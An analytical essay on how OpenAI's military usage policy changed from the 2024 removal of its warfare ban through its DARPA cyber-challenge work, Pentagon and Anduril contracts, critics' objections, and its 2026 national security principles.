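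The ban had not stopped the DARPA work. OpenAI said it was unclear what the old rule covered, which is partly persuasive. A cautious manager may turn down a proposal that might break a rule, and the public would not hear about it. But OpenAI could have clarified the rule by adding a sentence that exempted defensive cybersecurity and health care, and both projects could have gone ahead.

The best argument against a narrow exception is that OpenAI would soon have needed more exceptions. Armies also run hospitals, translate documents and deliver disaster relief, and a rule about acts rather than users treats a military hospital like a civilian one. With a list of exceptions, OpenAI would have had to amend its published policy for each new kind of military work. This would have been inconvenient for the company, but outsiders would have learned of each change.

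The old ban also restricted military use less than its wording suggested. According to Gizmodo, Wired's unnamed sources said the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms.

"Don't harm others" is easy for someone building a custom chatbot to remember, but hard to apply to an army. Identifying a military customer is usually easy, but judging whether a task contributes to harm requires tracing how the output is used. A summary of fuel stocks doesn't directly hurt anyone, but it could help a planner decide which aircraft will fly a bombing raid. The old ban, read broadly, covered that summary. The new rule offers the same protection only if "harm" includes such indirect uses, and OpenAI declined to say whether it did.

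The veteran suicide prevention project had a plainly good aim, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about its design. A bad chatbot for suicidal veterans could lead to deaths without being a weapon, so showing that the project wasn't a weapon doesn't show that it was benign.

### Is finding vulnerabilities defensive?

Finding vulnerabilities is dual-use work, meaning that the same skill serves attack and defense. Attackers and defenders both start by looking for an input that makes a program misbehave. The defender then fixes the flaw, while the attacker develops the input into an exploit, code that steals data or takes over the machine. A proof in AIxCC only had to trigger the flaw, so it was not necessarily a usable attack, but it could be the start of one.

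DARPA's contest awarded far more points for patches than for proofs that a flaw existed, which pushed the teams toward repair, something attackers seldom need. But a system has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so the contest also produced better tools for finding flaws.

The open release is harder to judge. Criminals, foreign militaries and the Pentagon's own hackers can use the part of a system that finds flaws and ignore the part that patches them. But software maintainers also got the tools for free, and the Pentagon gained no secret advantage from them. An agency that wanted a private stock of vulnerabilities would have had little reason to make the systems public.

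OpenAI bears little responsibility either way, because it supplied credits for models it already sold, and withholding the credits would have denied attackers very little. On balance the competition was defensive, because of what DARPA rewarded and what the organizers and teams did with the real flaws they found. The technique itself is neutral, and OpenAI's later decision to give vetted security workers looser restrictions than other users fits that view.

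### Three objections

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept in January 2024 that the new policy stressed legality over safety. She said the old policy clearly disallowed military work, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of warfare is lawful, so a customer can comply with the law and still do great harm. She expected language models, which are often biased or inaccurate, to make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties.

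Khlaaf was then engineering director at Trail of Bits, which later finished second in AIxCC. She objected to using unreliable models in warfare, not to using models to repair software, so her objection was consistent with the firm's entry in the competition.

OpenAI could have answered that its rule went further than the law. A defense contractor may legally make weapons, but the new policy still forbade using OpenAI's models to do so. That answer weakened in 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" within certain limits. OpenAI now also relies on technical safeguards and its own staff to watch for forbidden uses. These measures are better suited to stopping misuse than mistakes, because a model can misidentify a building for an authorized analyst without anyone breaking a rule.

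Khlaaf raised the problem of mistakes again after the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI and three other AI companies in 2025. By then she was at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told the defense technology site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved the office responsible for operational testing.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower rule still allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it didn't help develop weapons. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no involvement in weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

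Taken to its limit, this objection would apply to payroll software, army hospitals, and repairs to open-source code that soldiers happen to use. A company that works with a military at all has to draw a line. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) defends drawing it at the weapon itself, and argues that AI is a tool and the people in the military who use it will answer for the results. That line works well for AIxCC, because its patches benefit hospitals and banks as much as the Pentagon.

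The distinction between weapons and non-weapons uses works less well for software that carries orders to weapons. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, discusses a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that, according to Bloomberg, used OpenAI's openly available models. She writes that OpenAI told Bloomberg this use would have to comply with its policies. She notes that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger," and that whether the use complies depends on whether a tool for turning speech into digital commands helps to build a weapon, or whether the model can be judged in isolation.

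OpenAI's staff may also work close to combat units. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes a February 2026 contract amendment that allows OpenAI engineers to go to "warfighting support settings". These include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in January 2024 that the new wording was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. OpenAI could fairly reply that enforcement of the old ban was just as unclear, since the company had refused in 2023 to say whether it would enforce that ban. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described its enforcement in more detail, listing contract terms, technical guardrails and embedded staff, and said it would work with the Pentagon to remedy any violation it found.

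Outsiders can't check most of this. In March 2026, Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would settle what it allowed, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. The government later released parts of the contract papers after The Intercept sued, but blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section.

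Another released document described models with "minimal refusal rates", which would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI's account may well be right, but neither side has published the final text.

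### From DARPA to classified networks

OpenAI's policies continued to ban weapons work throughout the next three years, while the defense work it announced moved closer to combat.

In an October 2024 statement on national security, OpenAI (2024) cited the DARPA collaboration as work that fit its mission, but did not mention veterans. It repeated its bans on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and said that two of its teams formally reviewed each proposed use.

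In December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a military technology company, to improve defenses against drones. In a joint release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies presented the work as protecting US and allied personnel. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's biggest push yet into defense.

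In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI described the contract as a way to improve administrative operations, and its examples included health care for military families and "proactive cyber defense".

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The company again cited DARPA and accepted "all lawful uses". The tasks it listed were mostly clerical, and Albergotti reports that the model kept its standard guardrails.

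Later that month, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than the red line on weapons. Under it, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause doesn't apply where none of them does. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover those cases. Its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is an obstacle to putting a model inside a drone, but people could still use a cloud model to help choose targets.

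OpenAI and Anduril could truthfully call their partnership defensive, but the term is broad. Stopping a drone attack protects soldiers, and the target is usually a machine. The partnership otherwise had little in common with DARPA's AIxCC, which repaired software that civilians use. OpenAI was helping Anduril with a military system for detecting and responding to attacks in real time.

### The July 2026 principles

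On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security work and applied them to its existing Pentagon agreements. The accompanying statement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), still emphasized cyber and biological defense, but the principles no longer use defensive purpose as the dividing line.

OpenAI wrote that it did not believe in "a categorical distinction between offense and defense", because people can describe the same capability as either, depending on its purpose and context. Its principles therefore don't exclude offensive military operations as such. Under them, uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process need closer scrutiny.

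OpenAI's reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it matches the dual-use problem in AIxCC. But it undercuts how the company presented its defense work in 2024. If the same capability can be used for offense or defense, a reassuring example shows little about what else a rule will permit.

The principles instead limit how governments use AI. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) made without appropriate human judgment and accountability.

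Human judgment, in this sense, doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Suppose a commander authorizes a system to destroy incoming drones over one base for two hours, and the system picks each target itself. This could satisfy the principles, because a person made an informed decision about the type of target, the place, the time and the other constraints. If an officer has to approve every strike but gets recommendations too quickly to examine them, that might fail, since the principles require judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". This standard is more demanding than requiring someone to press a button, but harder for outsiders to apply.

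OpenAI compares its method to common law, in which decisions on particular cases gradually clarify the rules. Unlike courts, which publish their decisions, OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. It says it will communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Myers West's question about enforcement therefore remains largely unanswered for anyone outside OpenAI and the governments it works with.

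The usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 look stricter, but they allow OpenAI to exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, and give national security work as an example. The policies now ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", explicitly including conventional weapons. They also ban national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses that OpenAI hasn't reviewed and approved.

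The policies don't specify whether an exemption can cover weapons. They list limits that every national security customer must respect, such as human judgment over the use of force and the ban on mass domestic surveillance, but the weapons ban is not on that list. A partner that helps choose targets would presumably need an exemption, because that work is hard to separate from using weapons.

In January 2024, OpenAI could have adopted something close to its current general restriction with approved exceptions. The main difference is that exceptions written into the policy would have been public, while OpenAI can grant the current ones privately. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the three red lines as the limits in the company's Pentagon contracts.

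### Did the two projects open the way?

One reading is that the projects made wider military work acceptable. Days after OpenAI removed the ban, The Information said the narrower rule could give the company access to "the lucrative market of defense tech". That October, Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, called the change a "slippery slope" because the company was seeking military uses that it had banned a year earlier. OpenAI also kept citing its DARPA collaboration, and said in the GenAI.mil announcement that it was "building on" that work.

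This evidence shows that the DARPA work was useful in presenting later agreements, but not that it caused them. There is even less evidence for the veteran talks, which OpenAI didn't mention in its main defense announcements from October 2024 onward.

The other reading is that OpenAI's policy changed later, for separate reasons. The company says it held back from classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready, and in its July principles it attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats. These are OpenAI's own explanations, but other evidence also supports this reading. The Pentagon was pressing several AI companies to accept all lawful uses, and Google and xAI agreed before OpenAI did. According to Albergotti, some OpenAI employees wanted the military to have ChatGPT so that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would not gain an advantage.

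Fortune (2026) reported that the classified agreement also came at the end of a week in which the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. OpenAI said it wanted to calm that dispute, and the Pentagon's break with a leading rival also gave it a commercial opening, but neither motive was related to AIxCC.

Other companies' contracts also support this reading, since a company evidently didn't need a record of benign DARPA work to win military contracts. The Pentagon signed similar prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025. Anthropic and Google had also helped with AIxCC, but xAI had not, and it still reached classified networks.

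Deleting the ban on "military and warfare" probably mattered more than either project. Even if OpenAI had read the ban narrowly, it would have been very hard to square with the Anduril partnership and the warfighting contract. Competition and pressure from the Pentagon might have led the company to drop the ban eventually. But if OpenAI had made only a narrow exception in January 2024, it would have had to change the policy again before working with Anduril, and to defend that change with an anti-drone system as the example.
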